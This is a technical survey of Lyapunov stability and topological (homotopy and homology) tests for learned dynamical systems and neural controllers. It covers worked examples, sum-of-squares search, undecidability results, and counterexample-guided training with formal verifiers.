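# Lyapunov stability and homotopy tests for the reliability of learned dynamical systems

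## What a learned dynamical system is and what the two tests ask of it

A dynamical system is anything that changes over time according to a fixed rule, such as a swinging pendulum, a walking robot or the firing rate of a nerve cell. Its state is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and how fast that angle is changing. In a learned dynamical system, at least part of the rule is a function fitted to data, usually a neural network. It is usually hard to tell from the network's weights how the system will behave in states that the data did not cover.

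Two families of mathematical tests help assess whether such a system is reliable. Lyapunov methods, based on the theory that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out in 1892, test whether the system stays near its intended state or returns to it after a disturbance. Homotopy and homology methods come from topology, the study of the properties that shapes keep when stretched or bent. They test whether the system keeps to the same route around obstacles and whether the overall pattern of its motion keeps its shape. The two families developed in separate literatures, and a system can pass either kind of test while failing the other.

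### States, controllers and trajectories

The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) writes a continuous-time system as ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, and u the input, such as a motor's torque. A feedback controller is a function π that sets the input from the current state, u = π(x). Substituting it gives the closed loop, ẋ = f(x, π(x)), which has no free input, so the starting state determines the trajectory, the curve of states that the system follows.

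In discrete time, the state moves in steps according to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ). Some continuous motions are easier to study this way. In *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Dietrich, Madabushi and colleagues (2026) study a walking machine only at the moments when a foot strikes the ground. The Poincaré return map, which takes the state at one footfall to the state at the next, defines a discrete-time system.

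An equilibrium is a state p where the system stays if it starts exactly there. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese write this condition as f(p) = 0 in continuous time and f(p) = p in discrete time, once the controller is in the loop. Motion can also settle into a limit cycle, a closed loop of states that the system repeats, as in a steady walk. MIT's *Underactuated Robotics* stresses that trajectories starting near a stable limit cycle approach the cycle but may not synchronize with one another. An attractor is a set of states, whether a point, a cycle or something more complicated, that nearby trajectories approach.

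It matters a good deal which part of the system is learned. Engineers often know the physics and learn only the controller, so f is a textbook equation and π is a network. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) covers this case by treating the closed loop as one smooth function, so that a proof about it rests on equations that engineers had reason to trust before any training. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) deals with systems that are unknown except that their equations are combinations of known terms.

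In other work, the dynamics are learned end to end. A standard example in robotics is learning from demonstration, which *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) describes. Someone records a robot's positions and velocities over several demonstrations of a task, and an optimiser fits a vector field to these data. The field gives a direction and speed of motion at every position. It is a plan for the robot, not a description of it. *KoopMotion* (2025), a method of this type, leaves out the robot's own dynamics and relies on a separate low-level controller to follow the plan. A proof that the field leads to the goal therefore applies to the robot only as far as the robot can follow the field.

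Finally, the dynamical system may be the network itself, when the network has an internal state that evolves. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, gives the example of a single neuron that feeds back into itself: ẋ = −x + tanh(wx), where x is the firing rate and w is the strength of the feedback. For w ≤ 1, the only equilibrium is x = 0. For w > 1, there are three equilibria, an unstable one at zero and a stable one on either side, and the neuron can store a memory by resting at one of the stable ones. The equation defines the system, so it can't misdescribe an outside machine, but a small increase in w from just below 1 to just above it changes the number of stable equilibria from one to two.

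### Stability

Tedrake introduces stability with a pendulum moving in molasses. The drag is so heavy that the pendulum's initial speed hardly matters, and its angle x obeys ẋ = −k sin x for some positive k. The equilibria are the hanging position, x = 0, and the upright position, x = π, which repeat every full turn. After a small nudge, the pendulum returns to the hanging position but moves further away from the upright one.

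Formally, an equilibrium p is stable in the sense of Lyapunov if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0) − p‖ < δ implies ‖x(t) − p‖ < ε at all later times t. That is, for any tolerance ε, trajectories that start close enough to p stay within ε of it. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every trajectory that starts close enough converges to p. A frictionless pendulum hanging at rest is stable but not asymptotically stable, because after a small push it keeps swinging near the bottom without settling. Exponential stability also sets a minimum rate of convergence, since it requires the distance to p to stay below C‖x(0) − p‖e^(−λt) for some positive constants C and λ.

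Trajectories that converge to a point do not necessarily stay near it, even if they start nearby. Tedrake uses the same counterexample as Dahleh and colleagues, which in polar coordinates is ṙ = r(1 − r), θ̇ = sin²(θ/2). Every trajectory except the one that stays at the origin converges to the point r = 1, θ = 0. Yet a state just past that point, at a tiny positive angle, travels almost all the way around the circle before returning. Tedrake points out that a well-known controller for swinging a pendulum upright behaves in this way. A slight disturbance at the top can send the pendulum through a full turn, and engineers switch to a different controller to balance it.

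The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which trajectories converge to it. For the pendulum in molasses, the hanging position's region is −π < x < π, bounded by the upright positions. In practice the size of this region often matters more than whether the equilibrium is stable, because a controller that recovers only from pushes of a millimetre is little use. The usual way to prove stability and bound the region is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every trajectory, much as energy does in a system with friction.

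A function f has Lipschitz constant L on a region if ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two states x and y there, which limits how fast its output can change. Dawson and colleagues assume that the dynamics have such a constant locally, which ensures that each starting state has only one trajectory. A Lipschitz constant also allows a check at one state to cover nearby states. Suppose a quantity must be negative everywhere, equals −0.2 at a sampled state, and has Lipschitz constant 4. It is then negative at every state closer than 0.05 to the sample, and enough samples with overlapping neighbourhoods can cover a whole region. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues used similar bounds to transfer a stability guarantee from a network that approximates unknown dynamics to the true dynamics.

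### Routes and holes

A robot has to cross a room to reach a door, and a pillar stands halfway along the straight line to it. The robot can pass the pillar on the left or the right. Its path is like an elastic string pinned at the start and at the door. A string that passes on the left can slide into any other string that passes on the left, as long as neither circles the pillar, but it cannot slide to the right-hand side because the pillar blocks it. Paths that can slide into one another in this way belong to the same homotopy class.

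De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2024) define homotopy formally in *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments*. Two paths τ₁ and τ₂ with the same endpoints are homotopic if some continuous map η(s, r) into the free space, with s and r both running from 0 to 1, equals τ₁(s) at r = 0 and τ₂(s) at r = 1 and keeps the endpoints fixed for every r. Here s is the position along the path and r is the progress of the deformation. Even one pillar produces infinitely many classes, since a path may also circle it once, twice or more before going on to the door. Cao, Kwon and Sadigh (2021) note in *Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes* that a finite number is enough for most applications.

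*SHINE* (2024), a method for robots in crowds, notes that homotopy classes are hard to compute. Planners often use homology instead, which is an algebraic way of counting pieces and holes. The counts are called Betti numbers: β₀ is the number of connected pieces, β₁ the number of independent loops that surround a hole, and β₂ the number of enclosed hollows. *Persistent Homology* (2025), an introductory text, lists the counts for several shapes: a circle has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1, a sphere has β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1, and a torus, the surface of a ring, has β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 1. The free floor of the room with the pillar has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1. A second pillar would raise β₁ to 2, and a wall right across the room would raise β₀ to 2.

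The count is coarser than sorting paths into homotopy classes. Homotopic paths are always homologous, but with two or more pillars, some homologous paths are not homotopic. But homology also applies to things other than routes. The states visited by a system on a limit cycle form a loop, with β₁ = 1, while a system at rest stays at a single point. With recorded data, the count depends on how close two samples must be to be treated as joined, and *Topological Data Analysis* (2016) describes persistent homology as a way of examining these features at many scales.

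### Proofs, estimates and measurements

Papers on learned systems use the word "guarantee" for results of different strengths. The strongest is a proof that covers every state of a model within some region. Training alone cannot supply this proof, because it uses finitely many samples, while stability must also hold at the states between them. Yarbrough and colleagues therefore split the region into pieces on which their candidate Lyapunov function is linear apart from a constant, and check each piece in full. If the check succeeds, the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout the region, though the result applies to the equations and not the hardware. A failed check does not show that the system is unstable, because the candidate may be unsuitable. In one of their examples, an eight-neuron candidate violates the conditions in ten of its sixteen pieces, even though all trajectories converge to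 the equilibrium.

A statistical estimate bounds how often a property fails instead of proving that it holds at every state. Dietrich and colleagues look for a set such that a system starting in it is still there after one step, and test the set on fresh samples drawn uniformly from it. If none of 2,000 samples leaves, the upper bound on the probability e of leaving is the solution of (1 − e)²⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁹, or about 1.03%. The chance that the procedure gives too low a bound is at most one in a billion. In ten trials on a two-dimensional test system, the bound averaged 1.11%. Up to about one start in a hundred may therefore still leave the set, perhaps all from the same corner. The bound also covers only one step, and the same figure can't simply be applied to the next because the states are no longer spread uniformly over the set.

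Such estimates also depend on where the samples came from. The guarantee in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) applies to the starting states and controller that produced the data, because a different controller produces a different distribution of trajectories. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a set which contains a new trajectory with high probability may still lie far from the full set of reachable states. The rare states left out may be the ones that matter for safety.

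A descriptive measurement is weaker than either, but it is often the only evidence available. It describes what happened in some recorded runs, such as how fast neighbouring trajectories separated, how many loops the data contain, or whether the robot got to the door. For example, *KoopMotion* trains flows to follow the demonstrations and end at the goal, and in experiments they do, but the paper offers no guarantee of either property. Topological results can be more than descriptive, and Lyapunov results are not always proofs. A homotopy class computed for one run describes only that run, and a Lyapunov function checked only on samples does not prove anything about the states between them.

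### Converging without keeping the route, and the reverse

In the robot example, a learned vector field might take the robot past a round pillar on the left and on to the door. Reflecting the whole field in the straight line from start to door turns every trajectory into its mirror image. The robot is as far from the door at each moment as before, so for each ε the same δ still works, convergence is equally fast, and the region of attraction has the same size. Reflecting a Lyapunov function for the original field gives one for the reflected field. But the reflected field sends the robot to the right. If the demonstrators kept left for a reason, such as people sitting on the right, stability analysis will not reveal the mistake. Cao and colleagues start from the same situation, a policy that reaches its goal by swerving right when the new task requires swerving left.

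Convergence also does not rule out a collision. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) notes that learned motion fields often converge by construction but encode only the demonstrated task and do not handle obstacles that appear later. To rule out collisions, engineers use a separate certificate, a barrier function, which proves that trajectories never enter a forbidden set. The barrier function does not determine which side of the pillar a trajectory passes, since both left and right avoid it.

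The reverse case keeps the original left-passing field and changes it only inside a small disc around the door. There, the motion follows ṙ = r(ρ − r), where r is now the distance from the door, while the angle turns at a constant rate. The join is smoothed at the edge of the disc. The robot passes the pillar on the left, as demonstrated, but then circles the door at distance ρ and never converges to it. Its path is still in the right homotopy class if we cut it where it enters the disc and treat the disc as the endpoint. Learned fields can miss their target in practice too. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (2026) adds a supervising controller partly to bring a robot close to its goal when the learned field has no equilibrium there.

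The two properties are independent for a single trajectory, but the pillar limits what stability can achieve over the whole room. *Stability and stabilization* illustrates this with a dog, a stationary cat, and an obstacle between them. Somewhere the dog has to switch from going left to going right. The limit follows from John Milnor's theorem that the region of attraction of an asymptotically stable equilibrium must have the same shape as Euclidean space, with no holes. The floor around a pillar has a hole, so the region of attraction cannot cover all of it. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) states that no smooth feedback law can therefore make the goal stable from every starting point in a bounded domain with obstacles. The paper adds noise to obtain a probabilistic form of stability instead.

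Without noise, the robot must fail to reach the goal from some starting states. At best, these states form a thin line behind the pillar, between those from which it passes on the left and those from which it passes on the right, and a robot will almost never be exactly on that line. How many states fail depends heavily on the obstacle's shape. In the examples in *Real-Time Sensor-Based Feedback Control for Obstacle Avoidance in Unknown Environments* (2024), the robot gets around a strongly curved obstacle and reaches the goal, but when a flat or hollowed obstacle is in the way, it comes to rest behind it at an unwanted equilibrium.

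## How a Lyapunov function proves stability

Lyapunov's direct method can prove that a system returns to its equilibrium without solving its equations and following every trajectory. This is useful because most nonlinear equations have no usable solution. The method uses a function V of the state, and the proof consists of checking the sign of V and of its rate of change at each state.

### The direct method

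We place the equilibrium at the origin, with D an open region around it. The candidate V must be continuously differentiable, zero at the origin and positive everywhere else in D. By the chain rule, its rate of change along a trajectory is V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x). This depends only on the current state, so we can compute it without knowing where the trajectory goes next. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) quotes the two results from Lyapunov's monograph that underlie the method. In modern terms, if V̇ ≤ 0 throughout D, the equilibrium is stable. If V̇ < 0 everywhere in D except at the origin, it is asymptotically stable.

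The proof uses a sublevel set {V ≤ c}, with c chosen so that the part of the set around the origin, called Ω, is closed, bounded and inside D. A trajectory that starts in Ω cannot leave it. V changes continuously along the trajectory, so if the trajectory left, V would equal c at some moment and exceed c just afterwards, while the trajectory was still in D. V would then have risen inside D, which contradicts V̇ ≤ 0. *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Function for Outer Approximation* (2021) uses the same argument for any sublevel set that lies in the interior of the region checked.

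For a small tolerance ε, let m be the lowest value of V on the sphere of radius ε around the origin. Since m is positive and V is zero at the origin, there is a δ < ε such that V < m at every state within δ of the origin. V never increases along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts within δ never reaches the sphere, and the origin is stable.

To prove convergence, suppose V̇ < 0 away from the origin. V then falls along the trajectory towards some limit L. If L were positive, the trajectory would stay in the set where L ≤ V ≤ c, which is closed and bounded and does not include the origin. V̇ has a negative maximum −a on that set, so V would be below zero after time c/a. That is impossible, so L = 0 and the state tends to the origin. All of Ω therefore belongs to the region of attraction. For the proof to cover every starting state, V must also grow without limit as the state moves away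 from the origin in any direction, so that each state lies in some bounded sublevel set.

### A worked example

Consider the system ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y, where x and y are now the two components of the state. The second component decays on its own. The first grows while y is above 1 and shrinks once y is below 1. Ahmadi and El Khadir give the exact solution in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018): y(t) = y₀e^(−t) and x(t) = x₀e^(−t)e^(y₀(1−e^(−t))). For any given starting point, the last factor stays bounded while e^(−t) goes to zero, so every trajectory converges. Because we already know this, we can check how much of it each candidate Lyapunov function proves.

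The obvious candidate is the squared distance from the origin, V = x² + y². Its derivative is

V̇ = −2x²(1 − y) − 2y².

Neither term is positive when y < 1, so V certifies the open unit disc. A closer calculation gives a larger disc, x² + y² < 27/4, with a radius of about 2.6. But at (3, 2) the derivative of V is +10, so this V fails there although the system is stable. From that point the trajectory first moves away from the origin, and x rises to about 4.08 before it falls.

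Changing V slightly, to 0.2x² + y², brings the point (3, 2) into the certified region. The derivative there is −4.4, and the region is now the ellipse 0.2x² + y² < 27/4. We can make the ellipse as wide as we like by reducing the coefficient on x², but it still extends only about 2.6 above and below the x-axis.

The candidate V = ln(1 + x²) + y² works everywhere. Differentiating and collecting terms gives

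V̇ = −[x² + x²(1 − y)² + x²y² + 2y²] / (1 + x²).

The bracket is a sum of squares that vanishes only at the origin, so V̇ is negative at every other state. V also grows without limit in every direction, so the origin is globally asymptotically stable.

Although this system is built from polynomials, Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo proved that no polynomial of any degree is a Lyapunov function for it on the whole plane. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) includes this theorem among several results on the limits of polynomial candidates. Ahmadi's thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), proves it by comparing a candidate's values at two points on a trajectory. A trajectory from (k, k), with k > 1, reaches (e^(k−1), 1) after a time ln k, and a Lyapunov function must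 be lower at the later point. If V is a polynomial, its value at (k, k) grows no faster than a power of k, while its value at (e^(k−1), 1) grows exponentially, so for large k the later value is higher. (If V does not depend on x when y = 1, the same argument works at another value of y.) The logarithm avoids this problem because it grows only linearly in k at the later point. Ahmadi and El Khadir extend the result to ratios of polynomials.

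### Why a box is not enough

On paper we can check V̇ at every state in the plane, but software usually checks it only on a bounded region, often a box. A trajectory can leave a box while V decreases along it, but it cannot leave a sublevel set of V this way.

In the box [−10, 10]², a trajectory starting at (9.5, 9.5) has initial velocity ẋ = −9.5 + 90.25 = 80.75 and crosses the side x = 10 after about 0.006 units of time. It reaches x ≈ 4,915 before it returns. The logarithmic V falls throughout this excursion, but a check confined to the box covers only the first 0.006 units. If the equations were different outside the box, the trajectory might never come back, and the check would give the same result. *Learning Maximal Regions of Attraction on Compact Sets using Taylor Lyapunov Networks* (2024) makes the general point that a Lyapunov function is not guaranteed to keep decreasing once a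 trajectory leaves the computational domain. By the exact solution, about 35% of the starting states in this box lead to trajectories that leave it.

The remedy is to certify a sublevel set that lies inside the box. *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024) adds a separate condition for this, requiring the candidate to exceed the chosen level c everywhere on the region's boundary. For V = ln(1 + x²) + y², the minimum on the box's boundary is ln 101 ≈ 4.62, at (±10, 0), and the states with V < 4.62 fill only about 12% of the box. The quadratic 0.0675x² + y² fails on most of the plane, but it certifies the ellipse 0.0675x² + y² < 6.75, which also fits inside the box and fills about 20% of it. The quadratic therefore certifies more of this box than V does, even though V works everywhere. No certified sublevel set inside the box could fill more than about 65% of it, because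 trajectories that start in the remaining 35% or so leave the box.

Researchers don't always distinguish between the two kinds of region. Yarbrough and colleagues test their method on this system and this box, and take 8.3 seconds on average to train and verify a neural candidate. They describe the entire box as certified, and count this as an advantage over tools that certify only a region of attraction. The check shows that V decreases in the box, apart from a tiny square around the origin, but it does not by itself show that a trajectory from (9.5, 9.5) converges. That trajectory does converge, but proving it requires information about states outside the box.

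According to *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023), a Lyapunov function on a set proves that some region of attraction exists within it, but does not give the region's size or shape. Proving convergence from a chosen set of starting states requires enclosing them in a sublevel set on which all the conditions hold. Restricting the check to a sublevel set can also make it easier. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) requires V to decrease only at those states in the box where V is below the chosen level, since a violation elsewhere does not affect the proof.

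### When V stops falling for a moment

Many natural candidates satisfy V̇ ≤ 0 but not V̇ < 0. The state of a pendulum with ordinary friction is its angle θ and angular velocity ω, which follow θ̇ = ω and ω̇ = −(g/l) sin θ − bω. Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the pendulum's length and b > 0 is the friction coefficient. The pendulum's energy, suitably scaled, is V = ω²/2 + (g/l)(1 − cos θ), and its derivative is V̇ = −bω². This is zero whenever the pendulum is at rest, including at the end of each swing. The direct method with this V therefore proves that the hanging position is stable, but not that the pendulum settles there.

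LaSalle's invariance principle can prove convergence even when V̇ is zero at some points away from the equilibrium. If trajectories cannot leave a closed, bounded set and V̇ ≤ 0 throughout it, every trajectory in the set approaches the union of the complete trajectories in it along which V̇ is always zero. For the pendulum, V̇ stays zero only if ω stays zero. This happens only at the equilibria, because gravity immediately sets the pendulum moving again at the end of a swing. The sublevel sets around the hanging position with V < 2g/l exclude the upright position, so trajectories in them converge to the hanging position. Nikolai Krasovskii published the general principle in 1959, and Joseph LaSalle published it independently in 1960. The principle gives no rate of convergence, because V may decrease very slowly during some stretches of the motion.

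### Existence without a recipe

If an equilibrium is asymptotically stable, a suitable V always exists. José Luis Massera proved this in 1949 for systems whose rule is continuously differentiable and does not change with time. Write φ(t, x) for the state that a trajectory from x reaches after time t. Massera's function is

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(‖φ(t, x)‖) dt,

where α is a suitable increasing function with α(0) = 0. It adds up the distance from equilibrium, as measured by α, over the whole future. As the state moves along its trajectory, the part of the integral that it has already passed drops out, so V falls at the rate α(‖x‖). Kellett recounts that Jaroslav Kurzweil and Massera, in papers submitted within eight weeks of each other in 1955, showed that the function can even be infinitely differentiable when f is merely continuous. Kurzweil's version also allows several trajectories to start from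 the same state.

The formula contains φ, so using it requires the solutions that the direct method was meant to avoid. Our example is one of the few cases where they are available. Setting α(s) = s² and inserting the exact solution gives

V = x²(e^(2y) − 1 − 2y)/(4y²) + y²/2,

with x²/2 as the value when y = 0. Its derivative is exactly −(x² + y²), so it too works on the whole plane. But anyone who can write this function down already knows that every trajectory converges. For most systems the theorem promises that V exists and says little about its form.

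### Finding a candidate

For linear systems, the search is routine algebra. If ẋ = Ax for a matrix A, choose any symmetric positive definite matrix Q (one for which xᵀQx > 0 unless x = 0) and solve the Lyapunov equation

AᵀP + PA = −Q.

Lyapunov proved that a positive definite solution P exists if and only if the system is asymptotically stable, and V = xᵀPx is then a Lyapunov function. A nonlinear system usually behaves like a linear one near its equilibrium, with A as the matrix of partial derivatives of f at that point. In the worked example, A = −I, where I is the identity matrix, so choosing Q = 2I gives P = I and V = x² + y². The linear method therefore produces the same candidate that failed at (3, 2), but guarantees it only near the origin. This local guarantee is still useful because numerical checks have trouble at the origin, where V̇ is zero. *SCORE* (2026) assumes that a separate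 local analysis has certified a small sublevel set around the origin, and checks only the states between that set and a larger one.

Vladimir Zubov's method is designed to find the whole region of attraction. It replaces the inequality V̇ < 0 with a partial differential equation whose solution is below 1 inside the region and tends to 1 at its boundary. For the one-dimensional system ẋ = −x + x³, V = x² is such a solution, since V̇ = −2x²(1 − V). The set V < 1 is the interval from −1 to 1, which is exactly the region of attraction. In higher dimensions the equation rarely has a closed-form solution.

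Sum-of-squares programming automates the search when both f and V are polynomials. Testing whether a polynomial is nonnegative everywhere is computationally hard, even at degree four, so Parrilo proposed requiring V and −V̇ to be sums of squares of other polynomials. This condition is stronger, since a sum of squares is never negative, but much easier to test. The user fixes the degree of V and leaves its coefficients free. The two requirements then form a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently, and a solution provides both V and an algebraic proof. The bracket in the derivative of ln(1 + x²) + y² is an example of such a proof, although it was found by hand and for a V that is not a polynomial.

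The program can become large. To write a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables as a sum of squares, it generally uses a square matrix with (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows. For ten variables, this is 66 rows at degree four and 1,001 at degree eight. The program can also miss a valid function, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. Ahmadi and Parrilo construct a system that has a polynomial Lyapunov function of a certain degree but no sum-of-squares one of that degree. They also prove that raising the degree always solves this problem for homogeneous systems, in which every term has the same degree. Raising the degree does not help when no polynomial Lyapunov function exists, as in the worked example.

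Ahmadi and Parrilo conjectured that stable homogeneous systems, at least, always have a polynomial Lyapunov function. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026) disproved the conjecture in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* with a cubic system in the plane. In polar coordinates it is ṙ = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), θ̇ = r². The state circles the origin, moving outward on part of each turn and further inward on the rest. The function r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) decreases along every trajectory, but no polynomial does, nor does any other function with a convergent power series at the origin. A ratio of polynomials does work, because Ahmadi and El Khadir had proved that every asymptotically stable homogeneous polynomial system has a Lyapunov function of that kind.

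### How hard it is to decide stability

Ahmadi showed in *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for homogeneous cubic systems. Unless P = NP, no algorithm, whether or not it uses Lyapunov functions, can always give the right answer in polynomial time, even if the coefficients are small. This result concerns the worst cases as the number of variables grows, and many particular systems are easy to decide.

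In 1976 the mathematician Vladimir Arnold asked whether any algorithm could decide the stability of polynomial systems of a fixed degree. He later conjectured that none could for sufficiently high degree and dimension. Korda (2026) gave a computer-checked proof of the conjecture in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*. In the proof, the system's trajectories simulate a simple computing machine that runs for at most one step, then at most two, then three, and restarts whenever it reaches the limit without halting. Each restart pushes the state further from the origin. If the machine halts after T steps, it restarts at most T times, so the growth is bounded and the origin is stable. If it never halts, the growth is unbounded and the origin is unstable. An algorithm that decided stability would therefore decide whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can do for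 every input. The smallest dimension in Korda's result is five, and dimensions three and four remain open.

Korda's theorem concerns Lyapunov stability. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) proved the corresponding result for global asymptotic stability in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*. Their result holds for every odd degree of three or more when the dimension is high enough. For general polynomial systems, they extended it to every degree of three or more and to local asymptotic stability.

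For homogeneous systems, a procedure based on Ahmadi and El Khadir's theorem can still confirm stability whenever it holds. The procedure tries rational Lyapunov functions of increasing degree. At each degree, an algorithm due to Alfred Tarski determines in finite time whether a suitable function exists. If the system is stable, the procedure eventually finds one and stops. If the system is unstable, the procedure runs forever, and no program can compute in advance a degree at which it would be safe to stop.

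## Training a Lyapunov function and checking it at every state

Sum-of-squares programs need polynomials, and the equations of a robot with a neural-network controller are rarely polynomial. Many researchers therefore use a second neural network as the Lyapunov function. They train it on sampled states until it seems to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions. Then they run a separate program, the verifier, which searches the whole region for a counterexample, a state that violates the conditions. They add any counterexample to the training data and repeat the process until the verifier proves that none are left. They call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

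### The loop, step by step

In November 2026 Yarbrough and colleagues published a complete version of the loop in their tool Hyperlyve. The user supplies the equations ẋ = f(x), with the controller already trained, and a box around the equilibrium at the origin. The candidate V is a small ReLU network. Each neuron adds a constant, the bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

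Training starts with N states spread evenly over the box and minimises a loss with one term for each Lyapunov condition:

Loss = V(0)² + (1/N) Σ s(−V(xᵢ)) + (1.5/N) Σ s(∇V(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)).

The term V(0)² pushes V towards zero at the equilibrium. The sum of s(−V) penalises states where V is negative, and the sum of s(∇V · f) penalises states where V rises along the trajectory. The function s(z) = ln(1 + e^(8z))/8 is a smooth version of max(0, z). A violation of size 1 adds about 1 to the sum, while a condition that holds by a margin of 0.5 still adds about 0.002. This small addition is useful because with max(0, z), the worthless candidate V = 0 would have a loss of zero.

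Some conditions can be met through the network's design rather than through training. Yarbrough and colleagues correct the last bias after each round of training so that V(0) is exactly zero. They also fix the first layer's biases at zero, so that all the creases this layer produces pass through the equilibrium. The creases matter because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces and can have an isolated minimum only at a corner where several pieces meet.

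*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) uses the candidate V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)|² + xᵀPx, where φ is a network and P is a positive definite matrix. V is positive away from the origin for any network weights, so training only has to enforce the decrease condition. The loss uses a smooth approximation to count the grid points inside the largest sublevel set on which V decreases at every grid point. It therefore directly rewards a larger region of attraction, with no separate terms to balance.

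Once a candidate V does well on the samples, the verifier checks it. Hyperlyve divides the box into the pieces on which V is linear and returns a counterexample from every piece that contains a violation. If V rises at a counterexample, a local optimiser moves the point to where the violation is worst nearby. Training then resumes with these points and fresh random samples added to the data. The loop is not guaranteed to end, and if training keeps producing candidates that fail, it remains unknown whether the system is stable.

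### Why passing at the samples proves nothing

A one-dimensional example shows how badly samples can mislead. Consider the system ẋ = −x(x − 2)(x − 3) and the candidate V = x⁴/4 − 5x³/3 + 3x². V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. Its derivative along trajectories is

V̇ = −x²(x − 2)²(x − 3)²,

which is negative at every state except 0, 2 and 3. A random sample has no realistic chance of being exactly 2 or 3, so V passes at every sample, however many there are. Yet every trajectory that starts above 2 converges to 3 and not to 0.

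As the first section explained, samples can support a proof when combined with a Lipschitz constant. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) use this approach in *The Lyapunov Neural Network* for discrete-time systems, where V must fall at every step. They require the change in V over one step to be below −Lτ at every sample, where L is a Lipschitz constant for that change and every state is within a distance τ of a sample. The false candidate above would fail a similar test, because its V̇ is too close to zero at samples near 3.

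The drawback is that the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. If each sample covers a cube with sides of 0.1, a box with sides of 2 takes 400 samples in two dimensions, 64 million in six and about ten trillion in ten.

Richards and colleagues also made their candidate positive by construction. It is the squared length of a network's output, and each layer of that network outputs zero only when its input is zero. This rules out ReLU neurons, which map all negative numbers to zero. The researchers trained the candidate to classify states by whether the system recovers from them, and tried it on a simulated pendulum.

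Yarbrough and colleagues adapted their loss from *Neural Lyapunov Control*, which Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao published in 2019. Chang and colleagues trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together. Instead of a grid of samples, they used a solver that searched the continuous region and returned one counterexample per round. Most later work also pairs a learner with a verifier, and differs mainly in how the verifier works.

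### Solvers with a tolerance

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver determines whether any values of the variables make a formula true. Here it checks whether any state in the box has V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0. If none does, V meets the Lyapunov conditions throughout the box.

Networks and robot equations contain exponentials and sines, for which exact answers are generally impossible. The solver dReal therefore uses a tolerance δ. It repeatedly splits the box and discards parts that cannot contain a solution, then reports either that no state satisfies the formula or that some state satisfies it once the inequalities are loosened by δ. The first answer is a proof, but the second may be a false alarm. For example, a state with V̇ = −δ/2 can count as a counterexample although V is falling there. False alarms can then enter the training data and push the candidate in the wrong direction.

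Bechihi and Kapnopoulos use dReal, as do Fossil and LyZNet, two tools that Yarbrough and colleagues compare with their own. Fossil trains networks whose neurons square their inputs, which makes V a polynomial, and checks V on a box. LyZNet combines a quadratic function with a neural network and uses Zubov's equation to estimate the region of attraction. It certifies a region of attraction instead of a box.

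### Bounding and splitting

Another kind of verifier computes an upper bound on V̇ over a whole box at once. In the previous section's example, ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y, the candidate V = |x| + |y| gives V̇ = xy − x − y where x and y are positive. We want to prove that V̇ is negative for x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1.

The crudest method bounds each term on its own. The product xy is at most 2, −x is at most −1 and −y is at most 0, so V̇ is at most 1, which doesn't prove that V̇ is negative. Branch and bound applies the same method to smaller boxes and keeps splitting those that remain undecided. Cutting the box into quarters gives upper bounds of −0.25, −0.5, 0 and 0. We then cut each of the two undecided quarters into four, and all eight new boxes have upper bounds of −0.5 or lower. This completes the proof with ten boxes.

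A better bound makes the splitting unnecessary. Since x ≥ 1 and y ≤ 1, the product (x − 1)(1 − y) is nonnegative, so xy ≤ x + y − 1. Substituting this gives V̇ ≤ −1 on the whole box.

The verifier α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds of this kind throughout a network. For example, if the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 1, its output is never above the line (z + 1)/2. The verifier carries these bounds from layer to layer and adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the final bound. If the result is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box or treats a neuron's active and inactive states as separate cases. A graphics processor handles many of these cases in parallel. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* uses this verifier. Lyapunov conditions are difficult to verify because the bounds have to cover V and f together, and they loosen quickly over a large box.

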